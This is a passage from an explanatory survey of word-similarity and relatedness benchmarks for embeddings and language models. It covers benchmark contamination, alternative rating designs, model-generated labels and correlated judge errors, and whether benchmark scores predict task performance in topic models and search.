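Adding five examples to the prompt raised the first figure for antonymy to 73% but hardly changed the others. When the models gave consistent but wrong answers for a whole and its part, 59% of those answers were hypernymy, as if an engine were a kind of car. Antonyms were easiest, as in the experiment with Llama 3.1. But definitions are harder to work with than words, so the low figures for the other relations don't show how the models would do on the words themselves.

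### Benchmarks in the training data

SimLex-999 and WordSim-353 have been public for many years and are easy to find online. A language model may therefore have been trained on the pairs and their ratings, and may repeat the ratings instead of judging the words. *WinoWhat* (2025), which examines this problem for a test of commonsense reasoning, cites findings that tasks about facts or words are especially prone to memorisation, and that memorisation increases with the size of the model and how often a text occurs in the training data.

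There is strong evidence that language models have memorised other benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six leading models on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, by hiding a word in each question and asking the model to restore it. By its combined measure, the models had memorised 72.5% of the sampled questions on average, against about 5% expected from random guessing. Some of the partial matches may be good guesses from context, but the gap is large. The result can't be assumed to apply to word pairs, which are much shorter and give a model less to recognise.

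The usual check for test material in the training data looks for strings of words that appear in both. OpenAI used strings of 13 words for GPT-3. The check requires access to the training data, which outsiders rarely have, and it misses reworded copies. It could detect a whole benchmark file copied in its original order, but it can't flag a single word pair because two words are too short.

Contamination is most serious for ratings, since the training data may include the exact number the model has to produce. It matters less for cosines, because training on "coast, shore, 9" once or twice should hardly move the vectors for *coast* and *shore*. Training on lists of synonyms would move them, and nobody outside the companies knows whether commercial text-embedding models were trained that way. The reverse-dictionary vectors are probably also safer than ratings, because the model is given descriptions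 and never has to produce a similarity rating.

An evaluator without access to the training data can look for signs of memorisation. One way is to give the model several consecutive rows of the published file and see whether it continues with the right pairs in the right order. Another is to ask it to rate pairs with unusual published ratings, such as Arafat and terror in WordSim-353, which the original raters scored 7.65 and later raters scored far lower. A model that gives close to the original ratings for this pair and several others like it is more likely to be recalling the benchmark than judging the words.

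A model can absorb a benchmark's ratings without being able to recite them, so finding no signs of contamination doesn't rule it out. The most reliable check is to collect human ratings for new word pairs, using the same instructions and the same mix of relation types, and see whether the model does clearly worse on them than on the published pairs.

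## Building a test that keeps relations apart

An evaluator collecting new word pairs can keep the relations apart from the start. Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task*, proposed having people rank only pairs that share a word and a relation. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep a mixed list but collect two ratings for every pair, one for similarity and one for relatedness.

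### Four objections to rating scales

Avraham and Goldberg see SimLex-999 as a step forward, but they object to its format, which puts every pair on one numerical scale.

Some researchers think people should rank word pairs instead of scoring them, because similarity is relative. Ranking hundreds of pairs is impractical, so most designers ask for scores and derive a ranking from them. Scores are open to biases, such as some raters' habit of scoring everything high. MEN avoids a rating scale by asking raters to compare pairs, but the work is tedious and each pair's result depends on which 50 other pairs it was compared with.

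The scale also mixes relations. SimLex-999 raters knew that opposites should score low, but not how low. They gave smart/dumb 0.55 and winter/summer 2.38. (The 0.55 is Avraham and Goldberg's figure, slightly below the 0.60 quoted earlier.) This gap is about as large as the one between cab/taxi (9.2) and cab/car (7.42), where the first pair is more similar. A model loses points for putting smart/dumb above winter/summer, although neither pair should rank above the other.

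Even within one relation, some comparisons make little sense. People can say whether a cat is more like a pet or an animal, but it is odd to ask whether "cat" is closer to "pet" than "winter" is to "season".

The last objection is that Spearman's rho ignores how much the raters agreed on each comparison. Suppose 90% of them put singer/performer above singer/person, but only 51% put singer/musician above singer/performer. A model should lose a lot for getting the first comparison wrong and almost nothing for the second. This objection is weaker than the others, because a near-even split usually gives the two pairs similar average ratings, and rho barely changes when a model swaps two pairs that are next to each other in the ranking.

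### Ranking pairs within one relation

Avraham and Goldberg's design has four steps:

1. Choose one relation that the model should prefer. They avoid the word "similar" here because SimLex-999 raters scored category pairs like winter/season above cohyponyms and antonyms, which isn't the right order for every task.
2. Choose target words and collect three kinds of candidate for each. With hypernyms preferred, *singer* might have *musician*, *performer*, *artist* and *person* as positives, *dancer* and *song* as distractors, and *laptop* as a random word. Distractors are related to the target in some other way.
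3. Ask people to rank only the positives for each target, from most to least similar.
4. Turn the rankings into comparisons between two candidates. For two positives, record R, the share of people who ranked the first one higher. For a positive against a distractor or a random word, set R to 1 without asking anyone.

A comparison has the weight |2R − 1|, which is 0 if the raters split evenly and 1 if they all agree. The model's score is the total weight of the comparisons it gets right, divided by the total weight of all comparisons. These are the five comparisons that Avraham and Goldberg list for *singer*:

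| Comparison | R for the first word | Weight | Word that should be closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| person, musician | 0.1 | 0.8 | musician |
| artist, person | 0.8 | 0.6 | artist |
| musician, performer | 0.6 | 0.2 | musician |
| musician, song | 1 | 1 | musician |
| musician, laptop | 1 | 1 | musician |

The weights add up to 3.6, so a model that is wrong only about musician and song scores 2.6/3.6 = 0.72, and one that is wrong only about musician and performer scores 3.4/3.6 = 0.94. Without the weights, both models would score 0.8.

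The score runs from 0 to 1, but a model that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, so 0.6 is a poor result.

### Results in Hebrew

Avraham and Goldberg built two sets of Hebrew nouns, one with hypernymy as the preferred relation (75 target words) and one with cohyponymy (30). They took the distractors from word-association norms, so these are words that people readily connect with the target. Between 18 and 20 people ranked each group of positives. Each person worked on only one relation and first saw an example of what "similarity" meant for it.

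They then scored a word2vec model trained on the Hebrew Wikipedia with a window of two words:

| | Hypernyms preferred | Cohyponyms preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 0.646 | 0.659 |
| word2vec, all comparisons | 0.718 | 0.864 |
| Positive against positive | 0.763 | 0.822 |
| Positive against distractor | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| Positive against random word | 0.864 | 0.967 |

Agreement was a little higher than the 0.61 for nouns in SimLex-999, even though Avraham and Goldberg's raters saw no random pairs, which are easy to agree on. Avraham and Goldberg excluded 17.8% of their raters for low agreement, and Hill and colleagues excluded about a fifth of theirs, so exclusions probably don't explain the difference.

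When hypernyms were preferred, word2vec separated positives from random words fairly well, but it scored only 0.625 against distractors, a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. It did much better when cohyponyms were preferred, which agrees with the BLESS results, where static embeddings placed cohyponyms closest. A distractor in the hypernym set can itself be a cohyponym, as *dancer* is for *singer*, so this tendency lowers the model's score on that set and raises it on the cohyponym set. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two sets have different target words and the cohyponym set is small.

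The separate rows are more useful than the overall score. Judging by the size of the hypernym set, about 750 of its 1,063 comparisons are between a positive and a distractor or random word. These have full weight, so at least 70% of the overall score depends on comparisons that no rater made.

A later use of the design shows that models with similar overall scores can differ widely on rare words. *The Interplay of Semantics and Morphology in Word Embeddings* (Avraham and Goldberg, 2017) compared seven models that build word vectors from different information, such as a word's dictionary form or its grammatical tag. On the original sets, the scores ranged only from 0.687 to 0.719. On a new set of 163 comparisons for rare words, they ranged from 0.528, close to guessing, to 0.816. The rare-word set compares positives only with random words, because even that was hard for the models.

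A designer who allows inflected forms as candidates has to decide before collecting them whether *walking* should be closer to *hiking* or to *walked*, a question raised in the same study. Vectors that included grammatical tags tended to favour words with the same grammatical form, while those built only from dictionary forms favoured words with a similar meaning.

### Two ratings for each pair

Rating each pair for both similarity and relatedness measures how similar *singer* and *song* are, which ranking within one relation does not. In *AnlamVer*, Ercan and Yıldız (2018) collected both ratings for 500 Turkish word pairs, which they chose by hand to include 50 pairs each of synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms and meronyms. Twelve native speakers rated all the pairs for similarity and then for relatedness, taking 75 minutes on average. Ercan and Yıldız had dropped four other participants, one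 of whom finished in 25 minutes.

| Pair | Similarity | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| car, automobile | 9.16 | 9.33 |
| transparent, opaque | 1.16 | 7.16 |
| red, rose | 1.16 | 7.16 |
| loss, profit | 0.18 | 8.80 |
| loose, statue | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The two ratings distinguish synonyms, associated pairs and unrelated pairs, but not antonyms from associated pairs. For example, transparent/opaque and red/rose have the same ratings. Ercan and Yıldız expected this because the instructions were to give opposites low similarity scores. A set with two ratings therefore still needs relation labels.

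Average agreement between two raters was 0.748, higher than for SimLex-999. This may be partly because the researchers chose 150 of the 500 pairs for their low relatedness, and people easily agree on pairs like loose/statue.

Ercan and Yıldız found no pairs that were similar but unrelated, and they take this as confirmation of their model. The result mostly follows from a broad definition of relatedness that includes similarity. The language-model prompt in *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* uses a narrower definition and gives car/automobile 0.98 for similarity but 0.10 for relatedness.

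The designer also has to decide whether the same people give both ratings, since people who have just scored a pair for similarity may remember that score when they rate its relatedness. *A Word Pair Dataset for Semantic Similarity and Relatedness*, which covers 607 Korean medical pairs, used separate groups for the two ratings. Raters took 4.4 seconds per pair for relatedness and 3.0 for similarity, and they skipped more pairs when judging relatedness. *CoSimLex* (2019), whose pairs are rated in the context of a paragraph, collected both ratings in a pilot but kept only similarity, partly because raters agreed on it more.

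Relatedness may be harder to judge because people can find some link between almost any two words if they think long enough. The evidence is mixed, however, since the vague WordSim-353 question produced more agreement than Kliegr and Zamazal's stricter ones.

Rating each pair for both similarity and relatedness also lets later researchers select pairs that score much higher on one than the other. The TxThmNorms data, described in *Taxonomic and Thematic Relatedness Ratings for 659 Word Pairs*, combine material from four earlier studies. *A Pupillometric Examination of Cognitive Control in Taxonomic and Thematic Semantic Memory* used these data to select strongly taxonomic or thematic pairs, requiring a gap of more than 1.75 points between the two ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, and a weaker rating of at most 3.5. The taxonomic pairs averaged 5.11 for similarity and 3.05 for relatedness, and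 the thematic pairs 2.59 and 4.87. The researchers also matched the groups on word length, frequency and how easily people can picture the words. An evaluator could use the same method to compare similar pairs with associated but dissimilar ones, although it wouldn't separate synonyms from cohyponyms.

### Pairs labelled by language models

Human ratings on two scales are slow to collect, so these sets are small. The researchers behind *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness* instead had three language models rate 71,346 pairs. They estimate that rerunning their whole project would take about $90 in paid model calls. The pairs come from four sources:

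| Source | Pairs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 34,346 | Cohyponyms (18,600), synonyms (9,900), hypernyms (4,600), antonyms (1,300) |
| ConceptNet | 9,616 | General relatedness, location, part, use, cause |
| BERT | 14,961 | Words whose BERT vectors have a high cosine |
| Deliberate mismatches | 12,423 | Words far apart in meaning, from different domains or with different parts of speech |

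The mix of relations would distort a single correlation here too. Antonyms are under 2% of the pairs, so a model could handle them badly with little effect on its score, and the mismatched pairs are easy to rank at the bottom.

The prompt has separate examples for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and an instruction to give two sentences of reasons before the scores. To discourage far-fetched links, it caps relatedness at 0.20 unless the model can give a general relation such as "used for" or "located at".

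Some of the guidance is contradictory. The similarity scale puts opposites at 0.15 or below, and hot/cold gets 0.10, but the examples give rise/fall 0.30. "Part of" is among the relations that can justify high relatedness, yet stair/staircase gets 0.15. Averaging the three models' scores can't remove these contradictions, because all three worked from the same prompt.

The researchers checked the models against the human ratings in TxThmNorms:

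| Rater | Correlation for similarity | Correlation for relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Average of the three | 0.892 | 0.880 |
| Grok (not used for the set) | 0.706 | 0.848 |

Averaging helped on both scales. Grok matched people on relatedness better than any other single model but was far behind on similarity, so both scales need checking.

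The check covers only part of the set. TxThmNorms consists of pairs with a taxonomic or thematic link, so it provides little evidence about unrelated pairs or antonyms, and antonyms are a particular concern. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* found that model ratings correlated with human ratings on all 24 dimensions tested, sometimes more strongly than people's ratings correlated with each other. But the model ratings differed most from human ratings for antonyms on the verb pairs of SimVerb-3500, and for concrete words on SimLex-999. A high overall correlation can therefore hide errors in one relation, which a benchmark for separate relations should expose.

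The human ratings have also been public since 2016, so the models may have seen them in training. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) advises against using model-made ratings without checking them against human ones. It suggests checking on data published after the model's training cut-off, but adds that outsiders can't verify that date.

### Judging models by models

If the labelling models and the tested model make the same mistakes, those mistakes raise the tested model's score. For instance, if both overrate the similarity of *hot* and *cold*, the tested model scores better on that pair than a model that rates it correctly.

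*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that language models share errors. When two of the 71 models it compared both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so choosing labelling models from several companies only partly solves the problem. The models' errors were also correlated when they gave numerical ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

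Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, even with more capable versions of the models.

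The word-pair project had a similar problem. Its neural network, trained on model-rated pairs, reached a rho of 0.905 for similarity and 0.822 for relatedness on held-out pairs from the same set, against 0.667 and 0.506 on the human ratings in TxThmNorms. Shared errors may explain only part of the gap, because the two lists contain different pairs and the easy mismatches probably raise the held-out scores. Still, the scores against model-made labels alone would make the network look much better than the human ratings justify.

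Model-made ratings are therefore better for training a system, or for finding candidate pairs for people to rate, than for use as a test's gold ratings.

### What each design gives up

| | Ranking within one relation | Two human ratings | Two model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | One relation per set, about 100 target words so far | Several hundred pairs of any kind | Tens of thousands of pairs |
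| Comparison across target words | None | Yes, on a rating scale | Yes, on a rating scale |
| Similarity between relations | Fixed by the designer | Graded by people | Graded, as far as the models match people |

Without comparisons across targets, a model could give cat/pet a cosine of 0.9 and winter/season 0.3 and still get a perfect score. This doesn't matter if the model only has to list the words nearest to a given word, but it does if the same cut-off applies to every pair.

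Fixing the order of relations in advance also loses information. *Dancer* and *song* both rank below every positive, though a singer is much more like a dancer than like a song. The design also never compares distractors with random words, so a model can rank *laptop* above *song* without penalty. The fixed order may also contradict people's judgement. If hypernyms are preferred, a model must place *person* closer to *singer* than *dancer* is, and this comparison counts fully although nobody asked the raters about it.

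A ranking needs several positives for each target, which are easy to find for hypernyms and cohyponyms but hard to find for synonyms. A target with only one synonym can't be used for ranking, but it can still be used to test whether the synonym is closer to the target than the distractors are.

A designer can avoid some of these losses by combining the approaches. People would rate every candidate for a target, including the distractors, and the designer would publish each person's ratings. The share of people who rate *person* above *dancer* would then be a measured R for that comparison, which could replace the assumed value of 1. However, raters would have to judge seven words for *singer* instead of four.

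### What a new benchmark should publish

- The full instructions and examples, including whether antonyms count as similar and synonyms as related.
- The source of the pairs, and the rules for choosing and rejecting them.
- A relation label for every pair, with separate labels for association and no link, and the agreement between labellers.
- Every individual rating, as well as the averages, with the number of people excluded and the reasons.
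- Agreement between raters for each relation, and the method used to calculate it.
- The frequency, part of speech, concreteness and number of senses of each word.
- For any labels made by language models, the exact model versions, the prompt, each model's scores, and human ratings for a sample of every relation.
- The scoring program, and the score that random guessing would get.
- The publication date, and the number of similar pairs that the designers have kept private to test for memorisation.

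## Matching the test to the intended use

A breakdown by relation type can show that a model scores synonyms above antonyms, but how much this matters depends on the task. A search engine that adds synonyms to a query, so that a search for *couch* also finds pages about sofas, needs a measure of similarity. If it added *cushion*, it would return pages about other things. A program that sorts articles by subject needs a measure of relatedness, because *sheriff* and *burglar* suggest the same subject although they name very different people.

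Kiela and colleagues give a similar pair of examples. A program identifying an article's topic benefits more from knowing that *dog* is associated with *cat* than from knowing that it is a synonym of *canine*. For translation, similarity matters more, because *table* should not be translated as *chaise* (French for "chair") just because tables and chairs are closely related.

In their experiments, the wrong kind of vector cost many points on the synonym questions but hardly mattered for sorting news articles by topic.

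In shopping, the kind of relation that matters can change during a single purchase. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Product Search and Recommendation Track* (2026), which describes an evaluation of product search systems, distinguishes substitutes, such as two models of television, from complements, such as a phone and its case. A shopper who is choosing a television wants to see substitutes, but probably doesn't after buying one.

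Here are some uses with the pairs that matter for each:

| Use | Should score high | Should score low |
|---|---|---|
| Adding synonyms to a search query | couch/sofa | couch/cushion, hot/cold |
| Replacing difficult words with easy ones | purchase/buy | purchase/sell, purchase/shop |
| Sorting articles by subject | sheriff/burglar, hot/cold | sheriff/petrol |
| Suggesting alternatives to a product | two televisions | television/wall bracket |
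| Suggesting accessories | television/wall bracket | two televisions |

An evaluator can fill in such a row for any application, then run step 3 of the breakdown on pairs of the two kinds.

A model can work well for one use and fail at a closely related one. *Can Complementary Signals Bridge Similarity Islands?* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between text embeddings of baby products is 0.75 for substitutes and 0.37 for complements. The standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.08, so the two groups hardly overlap. If a shop recommended the nearest products to someone who had just bought a pram, it would mostly recommend more prams. It could find complements with a lower cut-off only if they score above random products, which these averages don't show.

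### Similarity and relatedness in topic models

Topic models, which find themes in a collection of documents, provide the most direct recent evidence that the choice between similarity and relatedness affects results. Each theme, or topic, is a weighted list of words, and each document is a mixture of topics. Older models such as LDA learn topics from words that occur in the same documents, and many newer ones also use embeddings from a language model. On Reuters news, one LDA topic starts with *gold, reserves, production, ounces, mine*. A topic from BERT-KT, which clusters BERT embeddings, starts with *rise, increase, fall, decline, drop*, a mixture of synonyms and antonyms.

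*Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* compares 17 models on nine collections, ranging from paper titles to full news articles. Each model produced 20 topics per collection, in ten runs with different random seeds. The researchers scored all 45 pairs of each topic's top ten words for similarity and relatedness, using the neural network they had trained on ratings by language models. They also put both scores on a common scale and subtracted relatedness from similarity to get a gap. On each of the three measures, the models ranked in much the same order across the nine collections, so a model's balance between similarity and relatedness seems fairly stable.

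They then tested whether these scores predict performance on three tasks:

- **Event monitoring** assigns a new document to the category whose average topic mixture is closest to its own.
- **Category retrieval** finds the ten documents nearest to a given one and counts how many share its category.
- **Synonym-aware retrieval** finds the top ten documents for each word in a synonym pair, such as *increase* and *rise*, and measures how far the two lists overlap.

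The researchers expected event monitoring and category retrieval to need relatedness, and synonym-aware retrieval to need similarity. The upper part of the table shows how much of the variation in performance each measure explains by itself, after allowing for differences between collections. Coherence is a standard measure of how well a topic's words go together in text. The lower part gives the coefficients from a regression with both scores.

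| | Event monitoring | Category retrieval | Synonym-aware retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share explained by one measure* | | | |
| Similarity | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Relatedness | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gap | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| *Coefficients with both scores* | | | |
| Similarity | −1.01 | −0.88 | +0.34 |
| Relatedness | +1.31 | +1.37 | −0.19 |

The coefficients have opposite signs on every task. Among models with equal relatedness, one standard deviation more similarity goes with event monitoring that is about one standard deviation worse. (The figures for synonym-aware retrieval are changes in the raw overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, so their size isn't comparable with the others.)

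Similarity explains nothing about event monitoring by itself but has a large negative coefficient when relatedness is included. This happens because the two scores have a correlation of about 0.84, since a model with good topics tends to score high on both. A model one standard deviation higher in similarity is on average 0.84 standard deviations higher in relatedness, so the expected difference in event monitoring is only −1.01 + 0.84 × 1.31 = +0.09. An evaluator who measured only similarity would conclude that it doesn't matter for this task.

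The same correlation makes the coefficients less certain, because they depend on the few models whose two scores diverge. The samples are also small. The event-monitoring and category-retrieval regressions use 46 combinations of a model and a collection, from the four collections with category labels. The synonym regression uses 38, from only five models. The same models recur in each collection, so there are fewer independent observations than these totals. Event monitoring and category retrieval also rely on the same distances between documents, and the researchers don't count them as independent tests.

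The Reuters results for the five models in the synonym regression show how rough the pattern is. The gap here is the plain difference between the two scores, so a higher (less negative) value means a stronger lean towards similarity.

| Model | Gap | Event monitoring: right category in top three | Category retrieval | Synonym overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | −0.336 | 0.585 | 0.688 | 0.23 |
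| ProdLDA | −0.299 | 0.520 | 0.662 | 0.15 |
| Thompson and Mimno's model | −0.222 | 0.159 | 0.374 | 0.45 |
| TNTM | −0.201 | 0.247 | 0.330 | 0.94 |
| BERT-KT | −0.156 | 0.412 | 0.574 | 0.76 |

LDA and ProdLDA, which lean most towards relatedness, do best on event monitoring and category retrieval and worst on synonyms, as predicted. But BERT-KT, which leans furthest towards similarity, beats the other two embedding-based models on event monitoring by a wide margin.

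TNTM's score of 0.94 on the synonym task is also suspicious, because on category retrieval the model hardly beats topics made of random words, which score 0.302. The synonym task does not test pairs of unrelated words, so a model that returned the same ten documents for every query would get a perfect score. Adding pairs like *increase* and *lawsuit*, whose retrieved documents should not overlap, would show whether TNTM returns similar documents only for synonyms or for unrelated words too.

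The study is reasonable evidence that the balance between similarity and relatedness correlates with performance, and weaker evidence that the balance causes the difference in performance. It examined the words in topics. Whether a model's score on SimLex-999 or MEN predicts its usefulness is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly with static embeddings.

### Do benchmark scores predict performance?

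Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, trained nine versions of word2vec that differed only in window size, from 1 word to 30. They ranked the versions by performance on eight word-similarity benchmarks and on three tasks: splitting sentences into phrases (chunking), finding names, and labelling parts of speech. The table gives the correlation between the benchmark and task rankings for four of the benchmarks.

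| Benchmark | Chunking | Finding names | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| WordSim-353 | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.88 |
| MEN | −0.98 | −0.83 | −0.97 |

The other four benchmarks also correlated negatively with every task. A developer who chose the window size by MEN score would have picked 25 words, which gives a chunking score of 0.869, compared with 0.914 for a one-word window.

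Chiu and colleagues suggest that SimLex-999 succeeds because it separates similarity from relatedness. That may be part of the reason, but their experiment can't show it. The SimLex-999 and chunking scores both fell at every step as the window grew, with SimLex-999 going from 0.344 to 0.271. Any other measure that fell at every step would have predicted chunking just as perfectly. All three tasks also depend largely on grammar, which narrow windows capture better, so the match may have little to do with similarity.

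Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky (2018), in *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance*, used a broader sample of 60 static embeddings and eight tasks. They found the same weak link between benchmark scores and performance on the three grammatical tasks. On the other five, which included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, embeddings with higher benchmark scores tended to perform better, so the 2016 result does not hold for every kind of task.

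To find out why embeddings do better on some tasks than others, Rogers and colleagues took 908 words, found the nearest neighbours of each in every embedding, and looked up how each neighbour relates to the word in WordNet, Wiktionary and two sets of association norms. This gave a profile of 21 features, such as the share of neighbours that are synonyms or have the same part of speech. Embeddings whose neighbours shared a word's grammatical form or part of speech did better on the grammatical tasks, while those with many dictionary relations among their neighbours, such as synonyms and antonyms, did better on the five other tasks. Free associations were only weakly useful.

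These profiles break down what a model puts close together, without using human ratings. However, dictionaries covered only 28.5% of the neighbouring words, and 46% were proper names. Comparing 21 features with eight tasks also gives 168 correlations, some of which will look strong by chance. Retraining the same model can also change a word's neighbours considerably.

A comparison of two embeddings shows that a profile doesn't settle which will do better:

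| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that are synonyms | 0.45% | 0.44% |
| Neighbours with the same part of speech | 31.7% | 35.5% |
| Neighbours that are fairly rare words | 96.1% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy at labelling parts of speech | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy at judging the sentiment of long reviews | 82.7% | 82.2% |

Words in GloVe have more neighbours with the same part of speech, yet GloVe is worse at labelling parts of speech. Rogers and colleagues conclude that a task needs a combination of features, and they suspect that skip-gram does better because it places rare words close to related ones.

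### Text-embedding models in search

Many current search systems turn the query and every passage into vectors and return the passages with the highest similarity. This lets them find passages that use different words from the query. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) replaced the items named in a small document collection with synonyms or, failing that, broader terms. The performance of BM25, a standard word-matching method, fell by more than 89%, while that of the Qwen3 embedding model fell by 38.9%.

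Opposites cause problems for text-embedding models, as they do in word-similarity tests. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tests these models on sentences with small changes of meaning. Replacing a word with its antonym or otherwise reversing the claim often caused errors, whereas replacing a word with its hypernym caused only about 9% of them. Some models were moderately accurate on reversed claims, but a few were right 40% of the time or less.

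Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in whole documents in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They had a language model edit documents to reverse a claim, using antonym substitution and five other kinds of edit, which produced 63,372 pairs of original and contradicted documents. On pairs where less than 2% of the text differed, BM25 scored the original higher 84% of the time. The embedding models Qwen3 and Jina did so 58% and 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

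The embedding models therefore barely distinguish a document from one that contradicts it. That isn't necessarily a mistake here, because the queries are topics and both documents are on topic. BM25 only counts matching words, so its preference can't come from understanding the claims. The edits probably removed some of those words. The result matters for tasks that depend on whether a document supports or contradicts a claim, such as checking a medical statement. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) reports that, for such tasks, handling supporting and contradicting evidence separately finds more contradictions than embedding search alone.

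Association can mislead a search too. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, found that eight retrievers favour passages that mention the answer the model expects, even when the passage states the wrong relation. In a hypothetical search for a scientist's birthplace, a retriever might return a passage saying that she died in the city the model most strongly connects with her, a connection that a relatedness benchmark would reward.

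Similarity cut-offs are also a problem when extracting one relation, such as all the synonyms or hypernyms of a term. In *OntoLearner* (2026), which tests ways of building category hierarchies, Qwen3 gave some unrelated concepts a similarity above 0.8, while true pairs of category and member ranged from 0.60 to 0.97, so no cut-off separates the two. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), on building a large Turkish synonym graph, calls cut-offs unreliable for synonyms because antonyms and cohyponyms can score just as high.

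### Should researchers drop word-similarity tests?

Faruqui and colleagues argued in 2016 that word-similarity tests can lead to wrong conclusions and that researchers should compare embeddings on real tasks until there is a better general test. Their objections include missing significance tests and ambiguous words, but they also think it is unclear whether a model should capture similarity or relatedness, and the right answer may be neither. For example, a good model for labelling parts of speech might treat *cat* and *man* as alike because both are nouns, and a word-similarity test would penalise it for that.

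They also object that the benchmarks lack separate tuning and test sets. Splitting them would help, but the benchmarks average only about 780 pairs each, so scores on the parts would be unstable.

Faruqui and colleagues accept that task-based testing ranks models differently for different tasks, since models capture different information. Their advice to test on the task itself is sound for someone choosing a model for a known use. The topic-model results and Chiu and colleagues' negative correlations both show that a general score can mislead badly. A few hundred real queries with judged results are better evidence than any list of word pairs.

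Rogers and colleagues reply that a task score shows which model did better, but not why, or what to expect on the next task. They would drop the single number and keep the analysis of relations. For example, a search engine can do well on average while treating *hot* and *cold* as interchangeable, if few of the test queries depend on the difference. Comparing synonyms with antonyms would reveal the fault directly.

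A breakdown only suggests a cause, as the GloVe example shows. A better test is to change the suspected property and measure the task again. Kiela and colleagues did this by retrofitting vectors with a thesaurus, and the retrofitted vectors did better on the synonym questions. If retrofitting had raised the SimLex-999 score but left the synonym results unchanged, a developer would know that the benchmark gain mattered little for that use.
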